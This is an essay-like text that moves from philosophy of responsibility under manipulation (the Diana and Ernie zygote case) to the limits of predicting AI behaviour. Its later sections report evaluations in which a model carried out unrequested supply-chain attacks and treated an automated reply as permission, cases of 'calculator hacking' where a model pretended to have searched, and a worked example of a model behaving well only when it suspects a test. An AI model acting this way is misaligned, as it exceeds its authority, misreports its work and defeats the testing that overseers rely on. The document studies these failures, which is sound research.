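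Kearns turns this into a dilemma. If Diana's manipulation helps make Ernie unfree, the story doesn't show that determinism alone would. If the manipulation doesn't help make him unfree, there should be a case without manipulation in which determinism clearly makes someone unfree, and Kearns doubts that anyone can describe one without assuming that incompatibilism is true. Patrick Todd replies that Diana may help us see that Ernie is unfree without being what makes him unfree. This position is coherent, but it requires readers to trust a judgment about Ernie after learning that what prompted it was irrelevant. Schlosser reasonably thinks this should make them less confident in the judgment.

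### Changing what Diana wants, can do and does later

Suppose Diana only wants Mary to have a musical child. She foresees that the child, Ernie, will also burn down a barn, but she doesn't care about barns and accepts the fire as a side effect. She still controls whether the barn burns, because she knows which zygotes lead to a fire and could make a different one. If she had made the same zygote without knowing what Ernie would do, she would have caused the fire without controlling it, because she couldn't have picked a zygote in order to start or prevent a fire.

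Philosophers disagree about whether Diana's intentions affect Ernie's responsibility. Fischer argues that they don't, because it is unclear why a creator's distant plans should affect what Ernie deserves. Robyn Repko Waller argues that a person deserves less blame for an act if somebody else intended it and intervened to bring it about. Gudmunsen sides with Fischer about intentions. In Gudmunsen's example, Diana foresees that implanting the zygote will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later, but this is not part of Diana's plan. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has still manipulated Mary.

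Now suppose Diana does want the fire but couldn't have made Ernie differently, because only one arrangement of atoms will survive in Mary. She can still decide not to make a zygote, so she can choose between a fire and no Ernie. But she can't choose an Ernie who leaves the barn alone, however well she knows him. Suppose also that an identical zygote would form naturally if she did nothing. The barn would then burn whatever she did. She would be like an astronomer looking forward to an eclipse, except that her own act would be one of the causes. Ernie would have no more power over his origin than before, so these changes to Diana's control don't obviously make him more or less responsible.

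Someone might object that Diana never had a choice, because if she belongs to the deterministic universe, her decision was settled long before she made it. This is a good objection if control requires an undetermined choice, but then nobody in that universe controls anything. On Dennett's account or List's, she can still be in control, because the barn would not have burned if she had decided against a fire.

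In the original story Diana doesn't intervene after making the zygote, but Mele doesn't say that she couldn't. If she has kept her powers, she may be like Black, who didn't need to step in but could have. If she dies the day after making the zygote, she is instead like Dennett's gunner after he has fired. Had she lived but lost her powers, she could only have waited for the fire, even if she came to regret her plan. Pereboom may be right that the delay doesn't affect whether the man is responsible, but it greatly affects whether anyone can still stop him.

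Diana loses little by acting so early, because she knows everything that will happen and will never need to correct a mistake. A maker who knew less would want to keep watching Ernie and be able to intervene. Diana's foreknowledge can replace later intervention only because she uses it while she can still choose the zygote.

### Which cause an act depends on most robustly

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) give another reason to treat Ernie differently from his naturally conceived double. They build on Woodward's work on causation and propose that an action has a causal source. As Gudmunsen explains it, the source is the cause whose presence or absence most reliably matches that of the action across different circumstances. If you decide to travel home, your decision is normally the source of your going. A friend's request may also have played a part, but you might have gone without it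 or stayed despite it. If a determined kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, your decision would not be the source.

Suppose Mary had moved to another town before Ernie was born. His naturally conceived double would have grown up among different people and might never have burned anything. But Diana would have foreseen the effects of the move and made a different zygote, so the barn would still have burned. In an ordinary deterministic universe, no cause from before a person's birth changes with circumstances so that one particular act still happens. Deery and Nahmias therefore conclude that the double's action has its source in his own reasoning, while Ernie's has its source in Diana's intention. If so, the second premise of the zygote argument is false.

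This soft-line reply ties the two questions together by holding that Ernie is not responsible because Diana's control over his act is so robust. But her intention isn't obviously a more reliable cause than Ernie's own decision, since the barn also burns if and only if he decides to burn it. Deery and Nahmias allow that two causes can be equally strong and that the agents may then share responsibility, which might describe this case better.

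Hannah Tierney and David Glick (2020) object that the source of an event may have nothing to do with who is to blame. In their example, an inattentive driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might turn out to be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is surely responsible. Gudmunsen replies that the source of what someone does can take away their responsibility only if that source is another agent's action, whether or not the agent intended the result.

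On Gudmunsen's view, it therefore matters who or what changed Beth. Suppose a freak electrical field had given her Ann's values. Mele thinks she would have lost her autonomy, just as she did when the dean's scientists changed her. Gudmunsen's view implies that she would have kept it unless somebody had arranged the field. Gudmunsen accepts this and compares the field to other kinds of luck, such as where and when a person is born.

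Relying on robustness is also in some tension with ignoring intentions. When Diana wants the fire, she would change her methods to ensure it, but when she merely foresees what Mary will do, she would do nothing to preserve that result if circumstances changed. Her act may therefore be a much weaker cause of Mary's behavior than of Ernie's. If the theory of causal sources explains why manipulation matters, intentions may matter after all, because they make one person's influence on another's behavior more robust.

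### Designed machines as manipulated agents

People who argue that robots can't be morally responsible often point to something robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to reflect on their own values. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by supposing that the engineers have succeeded. Their imaginary robot is conscious, has emotions, understands the consequences of its actions and adopts the values it thinks it has most reason to adopt. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities. It resembles Beth, whose values came from the dean's scientists.

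But Beth had her own values before the scientists replaced them, while the robot had none until its makers gave it some. The robot therefore seems closer to Ernie, and Fischer's reason for counting Ernie's mechanism as his own applies to it too. Critics also point out that genes and upbringing shape every human, so an argument that excludes robots may exclude humans as well. Gudmunsen reports that Hakli and Mäkelä answer that agents can be autonomous even in a deterministic universe, as long as their choices come from their own authentic goals and values. Gudmunsen objects that this doesn't explain why humans can have such goals but designed agents can't, since humans didn't choose where their goals came from either.

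In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. But they also say that people who hand decisions to learning machines lose control, and that even programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, because neither the machine nor any human seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

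One can consistently claim both that the robot isn't responsible, because people made it, and that its makers don't control it. But the second claim weakens the comparison with manipulation. The dean got exactly the Beth he wanted, whereas an engineer whose robot keeps surprising her is more like Diana in the case where her plan fails. Kearns used that case to suggest that Ernie might be responsible. How closely real developers resemble Diana is a separate question.

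*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) compares designing a machine to covertly manipulating it, because designers settle the beliefs and desires on which the machine bases its choices. A machine may therefore choose what it does and still fail to meet the control condition for responsibility. But if a future machine's design were abstract enough, the designers' influence might be too weak to excuse the machine.

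### Whether someone could design a responsible agent

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion is too strong. The paper argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although they are much harder to design under some theories than under others.

Gudmunsen's earlier thesis shows how large the difference might be. If Frankfurt is right that history doesn't matter, engineers need only give the agent the right capacities and the right relation between its desires and its values. Fischer's view would also allow them to build in a mechanism that counted as the agent's own. But on the view Gudmunsen defends, the designers' actions must not be the causal source of most of what the agent does, and no existing artificial system meets this condition. Even designers who sincerely want the agent to be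 free still have to choose its body, senses and ways of thinking, and it will act within those limits. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising approach is to let agents evolve, so that evolutionary forces can be the source of what they do.

Maciej Musiał (2022) argues that intentionally designing an artificial person is unavoidably manipulative, because designers can't respect the rational capacities of the persons they design. Bartek Chomanski similarly objects that programmers give artificial servants an overwhelming desire to serve, which in practice leaves them with only one career. Even if a servant can reflect on this desire, it will probably not choose differently.

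Both complaints are about how the designers behave, and they don't settle whether the servant is responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen reports that Musiał and Chomanski both think an artificial servant could still be autonomous. So an agent could be responsible for its own actions even if its designer acted wrongly in making it.

Musiał suggests that designers could avoid manipulation by leaving an artificial person's desires to chance. Suppose a designer writes a list of a hundred desires and a computer draws one at random. The designer can't choose which desire the agent will have, but she can guarantee that it will be one of the hundred. If all hundred would lead the agent to serve her, she gets a servant whichever one is drawn. Gudmunsen similarly worries that writing the list might give the designer too much influence over what the agent does. Generating the desires themselves at random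 might avoid this, but Gudmunsen doubts that the result would be a coherent agent.

### Agents that rewrite their own tables

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) consider whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They imagine agents run by internal tables, which are unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable, and distinguish what a user can see of an agent from what its designer can see.

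Grodzinsky and her colleagues argue that if the agent can't modify its table, it is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behavior. From the designer's view, this agent differs from a human. If the table is fully modifiable, the agent may be able to learn and have something like intentions, and may even meet other philosophers' conditions for moral agency. Grodzinsky and her colleagues hold that the designer still has strong moral responsibility in this case.

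An agent can change its internal table without changing its response table. Suppose the online shop's refund model keeps an internal table of rules that it can edit. After the fiftieth fraudulent refund, it deletes the rule for paying people who claim to be administrators. Its response table stays the same, because a condition includes everything that has happened to the model so far. The response table always had one row for a claim made before the fiftieth fraud and another for a claim made after it.

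A maker with Diana's knowledge would have foreseen every edit and could have chosen the starting rules accordingly, so the model's ability to rewrite them would not reduce her control. A developer who knew only the rules she had installed would predict the model correctly until the first edit. To keep control after that, she would need to be able to read the new rules and change them back. Grodzinsky and her colleagues would hold her responsible for what the model did even if she could do neither.

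## How well developers can predict a model's behaviour

Diana knew what each zygote would become before she made it, but the developers of a language model have to build it first and then find out how it behaves. They have a great advantage over someone who studies people, because they own the program and can run it as often as they like on any condition they can write down in full. This lets them fill in any row of the response table, though not every row.

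Suppose the online shop's customers knew only 10,000 words and always wrote exactly twenty. They could send 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ different messages. Most would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ messages, and a developer who tested a million every second would need about three million years to test them all. Testing would take even longer if the developer also repeated trials and varied the earlier turns in the conversation, the shop's instructions and anything the model can look up.

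Developers also don't always know which condition they are testing. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had several models try to break into a simulated company network that it had built itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a wrongly configured router let a model reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI had intended.

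Developers infer how a model would behave under most conditions from how it behaved under the ones they tested. These inferences tend to be more accurate when the tested conditions resemble those that users later create.

### What a clean test can miss

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of catching it. If the model then had a hundred million conversations with real users, about ten would end in catastrophe. After a million test conversations without a catastrophic failure, a tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about three in a million, and only for conversations like the ones in the test. A note added to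 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to detect risk from a test in which no bad behavior occurs. They estimated the probability that each query would produce the behavior, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that produces the behavior once in a thousand tries will usually look harmless if tried once, but it is a worse sign than one that produces it once in a million.

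Their forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test:

1. Convert each query's probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a much larger n.

If the line fits, −log p for the worst query in n shrinks by the same factor every time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose a less reliable version of the shop's refund model occasionally pays people who don't claim to be administrators. If the most effective message in 100 gets a refund once in 10,000 tries, and the most effective in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 tries, then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91 (using natural logarithms), or to three quarters of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases in n reduce it to 5.18 and then 3.89. The most effective message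 in 100,000 should therefore work about 2 percent of the time, although the tester may never have seen an improper refund.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared each forecast with the worst query in a much larger subset. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all their settings. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72 percent.

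Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method under less hostile conditions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a business might give a model, such as telling it to be a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a way of gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. But they caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

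A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is one in a thousand, the true rate could be one in a hundred, which might change a decision about whether to release the model. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who study the model and adapt. It predicts how dangerous the worst query will be without identifying that query, so a developer could learn that some condition very probably triggers dangerous behaviour and still not know which condition to block.

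### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how a model would behave after release, then compared their predictions with what it did. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A separate model then graded the replies for 20 types of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used.

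In the terms used so far, the old conversations supply the conditions and the new model supplies the responses. Let P(c) be how often condition c comes up, and m(c) the probability that the model misbehaves under it. The rate of misbehavior is then

rate = Σ P(c) × m(c)

The sum runs over all conditions. Sampling real conversations makes it possible to estimate this average without knowing most of the individual terms.

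The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its predictions before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. When the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. For the types of misbehavior that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation's predictions were right 92 percent of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

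A much cruder method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did almost as well on GPT-5.4. It gave a better prediction than the simulation for 9 of the 20 types, and the simulation was no better on average across all 20. This is partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour were close to its predecessor's. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

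The largest error concerned what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. The rates still didn't match the real ones, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from using old conversations. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The developers had the right model and nearly the right conversations, but other differences in the condition changed what the model did.

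This is a bigger problem for models that act through tools, because the condition includes files, websites and the state of other people's computers. Developers can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, since the harm they are trying to predict could occur during the test. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies instead. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls, and access to network services that it could read but not change. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent when the imitating model didn't have these resources. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the imitation about 50 percent of the time.

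An outsider with access to the same model can predict its behaviour in use less accurately than OpenAI can, because OpenAI also knows what its users tend to write. When the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the predictions about which of two models would behave better were right 64 percent of the time.

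Even a correct forecast can go out of date while the model stays the same. In the firm's example, the sender claimed to be an administrator in one request in five, so one in five ended in a refund. If news of the trick spread and that share rose to two in five, refunds would double with no change in the response table. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though changes to the model's instructions during that time may explain part of this.

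### Conditions that nobody has tried

These methods work best when future conditions resemble past ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer about an agent in a new environment from watching it in a familiar one. They made several assumptions that help the observer. They assumed that the agent acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it always takes the action this model rates best for its goal, which the observer can measure. They also assumed that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what its actions lead to in the familiar environment.

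They claim only that such a model can describe an AI system's behaviour, not that the system literally contains one. A separate paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), gives some support to the assumption. It proves that an agent able to generalize to a wide enough range of tasks must have a world model encoded in its policy, the rule that determines its actions. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model.

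Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The result is good or bad and depends partly on the patient's blood pressure. The system has an exact model of how its current patients respond. Two fifths of them have healthy blood pressure, and treatment 0 works for half of this group while treatment 1 works for all of it. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. An observer who has seen every past decision and result wants to predict which treatment the system will choose for them.

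The observer can't know, because at least two world models agree about everything that has happened so far and disagree about the new patients:

| World model | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The past data do limit what the system can predict. For the two fifths whose pressure was already healthy, the second drug changes nothing. Nobody has seen the other three fifths with healthy pressure, so the system's prediction for them could be anything. Its estimate of the share of patients for whom treatment 1 works must therefore be between 40 and 100 percent, and its estimate for treatment 0 must be between 20 and 80 percent. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anything from 40 − 80 = −40 percentage points to 100 − 20 = +80. Since the range includes both negative and positive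 values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In a simple case like this one, where the outcome is yes or no and the agent has no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out action d\* if some other action d satisfies

P_d(good, z) > P_d\*(good, z) + 1 − P(z)

Here z is the new state of affairs, P(z) is how common it was before, and P_d(good, z) is how often z and a good result occurred together under action d. The left side is the least the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the most it could expect from d\*. If nine tenths of the old patients had had healthy pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would have had to work for at least 90 percent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 55 percent. The observer could then be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the prediction is certain whenever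 more than two thirds of the old patients have healthy pressure.

Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the range of actions it might take. But if the agent learns that something about its environment has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it changed, they can't rule out any action based on the agent's past behaviour.

These limits apply to an observer who can only watch the system. A developer who could describe the new patients to the system would not need to infer its beliefs, because she could run it and see which treatment it chose. The result is most relevant when nobody can reproduce the new condition beforehand, such as one involving a market, a war or a technology that doesn't exist yet. Real systems also make mistakes and may not be pursuing the goal observers assume, so observers may be able to conclude even less than the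 theorem allows.

### Guessing whether an AI will succeed

A person who supervises a system while it works has to judge each case as it arises. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this, using a video game in which the player must land a spaceship between two flags on the Moon. The 119 student participants first played 30 rounds themselves, and on average only about one landing in ten succeeded.

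Participants then watched recordings of 20 landings by a human and 20 by an AI system that had learned the game by trial and error. Each recording stopped after half to three quarters of the landing, and participants earned money for correctly guessing whether the landing would succeed. Kandul and colleagues chose recordings in which the human and the AI each succeeded in 60 percent of landings. Only some participants knew whether a human or an AI was flying.

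| Who was flying | Correct guesses, successful landings | Correct guesses, failed landings |
|---|---|---|
| AI, participants told | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Human, participants told | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| AI, participants not told | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Human, participants not told | 65.6% | 66.2% |

People predicted the human pilot better than the AI in every comparison. Telling them who was flying made no difference, so the likely reason is how the AI flew. Humans tended to steady the ship above the landing area and then descend, while the AI often flew outside the flags and slid along the ground into place.

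Kandul and colleagues compare these results with the 50 percent that a coin toss would achieve, but they also note that always guessing "success" would have been right 60 percent of the time. People's guesses about the AI were right about 59 percent of the time overall, so someone who knew only the AI's success rate and never looked at the screen would have done just as well. Participants therefore gained little from watching the AI, though this doesn't show that they reasoned badly, since they didn't know its success rate.

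They also didn't notice the difference, believing they had predicted the AI and the human equally well. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

The participants were students who had played an unfamiliar game for a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence about engineers who work with one system for months. More generally, a supervisor who can intervene may do so at the wrong moments without realizing it. Kandul and colleagues call predictability a prerequisite for effective human control. That is reasonable for a supervisor who has to stop a failure before it happens, but too strong for control in general, since a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything.

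### Knowing how often, but not when

Developers usually know a model's behavior as the rate at which it does something. On September 28, 2026, AISI published results from tests in which GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, worked on security tasks in a simulation. In some runs it carried out a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the task's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and it cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

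If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is

1 − (1 − 0.292)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

So a tester could expect about three runs in a batch of ten to include an attack, and could be almost certain that at least one would, but could not predict which ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs would be about 48 percent.

A rate of 29.2 percent could come from very different response tables. In one, every condition carries a 29.2 percent chance of an attack. In another, 29.2 percent of the conditions always lead to an attack and the rest never do. A tester who sampled conditions at random and tried each one once couldn't tell these tables apart, but she could if she repeated each condition many times.

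Which table is right matters a great deal to someone who wants to prevent attacks. If particular conditions always led to an attack, she could learn to recognize and avoid them, and might eliminate attacks altogether without changing the model. If every condition carried the same risk, the rate would stay at 29.2 percent whichever conditions she chose. Knowing the whole table would then help her decide only whether to use the model and how closely to monitor it.

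GPT-6 Astra's real table is probably somewhere in between. AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, but the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A different reply might well have changed the rate, and a developer could test this.

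The increase from one model to the next also suggests that forecasts based on older models can be wrong. The absence of attacks in GPT-5.5's runs gave little reason to expect them in nearly a third of GPT-6 Astra's. AISI could look for this behavior because similar incidents had already happened, and it describes detecting failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and unsolved problem.

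### Whether more capable systems are unpredictable in principle

Some writers expected prediction to fail for a deeper reason. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even knowing its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions.
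2. The person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the system.
4. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

The second step is doubtful if people may use tools. A programmer can predict a chess program's next move by running another copy of it, though she could never have found the move herself. Yampolskiy might reply that the copy is doing the predicting, and he mentions the view that some programs are so complex that nobody can learn what they will do without running them. For control, though, it hardly matters whether she or the copy makes the prediction, provided that she can recreate the condition and get the answer in time. The argument also rules out only predicting every decision. People can still predict some decisions, just as a mediocre chess player can often see that a grandmaster is about to take her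 queen.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that statistical prediction remains possible and that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps. The developers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, knew it would play to win, and it did win, even though they didn't know which moves it would make.

AISI's simulated company network is a more recent example. AISI told the models which password data to recover but not how, and it had not planted a route for them to find. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test, so the outcome became predictable only after somebody had run the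 model. A tester could now confidently predict that a thirteenth run would succeed under the same conditions, but would still struggle to predict how.

Most of the failures of prediction described here can be explained without superior intelligence. Using a web browser as a calculator is a plan that humans can follow. The lunar lander program was a small, specialized system, and people found it hard to predict because it flew in an unfamiliar way. Yampolskiy allows for such cases, though his rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. In the evidence from OpenAI and AISI, the difficulties came from untested conditions, environments that didn't match, and chance. A gap in intelligence may add to these difficulties, but closing it wouldn't remove them.

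Yampolskiy also quotes a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked on the theory of advanced AI, that people might "select among possible consequences by selecting among possible designs". Someone who wants to win a chess game can choose the strongest program available and let it play, without foreseeing any of its moves. This works because in chess any legal move that leads to a win is acceptable. In AISI's supply-chain tests, however, the harm was in the steps the model took, so a tester who correctly predicted only that it would finish its assigned task would have missed the harm.

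## Agents that behave differently because they are predicted or tested

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. Someone who knew both responses still couldn't feed the box a true prediction, but she could make it flash either color by feeding it a prediction of the other.

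Suppose an agent hears a prediction P and then does f(P). The prediction comes true only if P = f(P). With two possible acts, A and B, there are four possible functions f.

| Agent | Told A | Told B | Predictions that come true | Acts the announcer can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | A | B | Both | Both |
| Contrary | B | A | Neither | Both |
| Set on A | A | A | A | Only A |
| Set on B | B | B | B | Only B |

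Steering an agent and correctly announcing what it will do are different abilities. The announcer can steer the contrary agent as well as the obliging one, although everything she tells the contrary agent is false. Parents sometimes steer a stubborn child this way, by telling him he won't finish his peas. The announcer can tell the truth to an agent set on A, but she can't get it to do anything else.

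### The paradox of predictability

The box poses a philosophical puzzle if the universe is deterministic. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature could work out the whole future. Such an intellect should be able to predict which light the box will flash, but the prediction will be wrong if the intellect has to reveal it to the box.

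The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that cases like this reveal an essential unpredictability in human behavior. In his version, the agent has the same information as the predictor and can calculate just as well, so it works out the prediction without being told and does the opposite. Several critics treated this as a race to be won by whoever calculated faster.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2010) rules out the race between predictor and agent by making the predictor commit to a prediction at a fixed time. The predictor must write down 0 or 1, and the agent later chooses 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if the two numbers match. But if the agent reads the prediction and always chooses the other number, they can't match, whichever number the predictor writes. A faster computer or better data wouldn't help. The agent doesn't need free will to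 do this, since a simple program can read the prediction and output the other number.

Rummens and Cuypers compare this predictor with an imaginary observer outside the universe. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state U₀ fixes both the written prediction and the choice:

- P = g(U₀)
- A = h(U₀)

The outside observer makes a separate prediction, P\*, which affects nothing in the universe. Requiring P\* = A adds a third equation and a third unknown, so there is always a solution. The predictor inside the universe has to satisfy P = A, which adds a third equation but no new unknown, so there may be no solution.

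Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then choose 1, and anyone who knows about the default, including the predictor, can foresee this. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven wrongly assumed that if the predictor can't produce a correct answer, its information must leave the choice open.

Victor Gijsbers (2021) instead claims that every version of the paradox results from undecidability, meaning roughly that no method of calculation can settle the answer, and he describes a case that depends on it. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that the case works but replies that other versions are fully decidable. Ismael's box seems to support Rummens, because it can be described by a two-row table, and anyone who sees what goes in can say what will come out.

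Ismael also argues that no predictor inside the universe could know enough to be Laplace's intellect. The laws determine a future event only given everything that could affect it. In the space-time of special relativity, that always includes influences that have not yet had time to reach the predictor. This limit is separate from the paradox and applies even to a predictor who never reveals its predictions.

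Some philosophers have used the paradox of predictability to defend free will in a deterministic universe. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) rejects this argument. Rummens and Cuypers also think unpredictability and freedom aren't directly connected, because a machine without a mind can defeat predictions and a person can choose freely even if somebody correctly predicted the choice. List agrees that a correctly predicted choice can be free.

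### Predictors who say nothing

The paradox doesn't arise if the predictor keeps its prediction secret. Suppose the box flashes green if nobody gives it any input. A person who knows this, and knows that nobody will, can write down "green", keep the note in her pocket and be right. Rummens makes a similar point about a predictor that has worked out the agent's choice. The predictor has a correct prediction in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false.

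Keeping the prediction secret limits how she can use it. Rummens warns that someone who secretly uses a prediction in dealing with an agent may give it away. An investor who expects a share price to rise and quietly buys many shares may alert other traders. In other cases, the prediction's effect on what it predicts is too small to matter. Rummens and Cuypers note that calculating Jupiter's orbit has a gravitational effect on Jupiter that astronomers can safely ignore. Predictions about people are more likely to affect what they predict. Ismael notes that published election forecasts influence who votes.

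These effects can also be useful to the predictor. Ismael imagines asking an oracle what answer is about to appear on its screen. Any answer it displays will be true, so it can choose the one whose effects it likes best. Someone talking to the obliging agent can also choose between predictions by their effects, since whichever one she tells it will come true. She can do the same with the contrary agent, although whichever one she tells it will be false. By Garrabrant's theorem, she cannot in either case find out what the agent will do before deciding what to tell it.

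Rummens and Cuypers suggest that the agent has some control too, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control" and argue is possible even in a deterministic universe. People go along with some predictions and defy others, for instance when they discover that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. Ismael's box has very little of this control because it always defies the prediction, so anyone who knows its table can steer it. An agent that defied only manipulators would be harder to steer, because the announcer would also have to hide her motives.

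### Finks and masks

Tests can interfere with what they measure in much the same way as announcements. Philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility, distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the test changes the disposition itself. C. B. Martin imagined a wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. In one version the wire is live, but when a conductor touches it, the device instantly makes it dead until the contact ends, so an electrician who tests the wire will always conclude that it is dead. In the second, a mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. A glass packed in foam may survive a fall, though it is still fragile.

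Neither would mislead someone who knew the whole response table. The electrician is right that the wire is dead when something touches it, and is wrong only in assuming that it is also dead the rest of the time.

An ordinary test doesn't change a language model's weights, the numbers set during its training, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is more like the glass in foam than the finked wire. A model that kept learning during the test could be like the wire.

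Being tested can change a model's behavior only through the input the model receives. If that input is exactly the same in a test as in real use, the model is under the same condition, and the probabilities of its possible replies are the same. The test can then serve as a guide to real use, but it may be a poor guide if something in the input suggests a test.

Let q be the share of test conversations in which the model suspects a test. Let m_T be how often it misbehaves when it does, and m_U how often it misbehaves when it doesn't. Then

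rate in the test = q × m_T + (1 − q) × m_U

Suppose a version of the shop's refund model never makes improper payments in conversations it classifies as tests, but makes them in 10 percent of all others. If it classifies 80 percent of test conversations and 1 percent of real ones as tests, the testers will find improper payments in 2 percent of test conversations, while the rate in real ones will be 9.9 percent. If it classified every test conversation as a test, the testers would find no improper payments, however often it made them to real customers.

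### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

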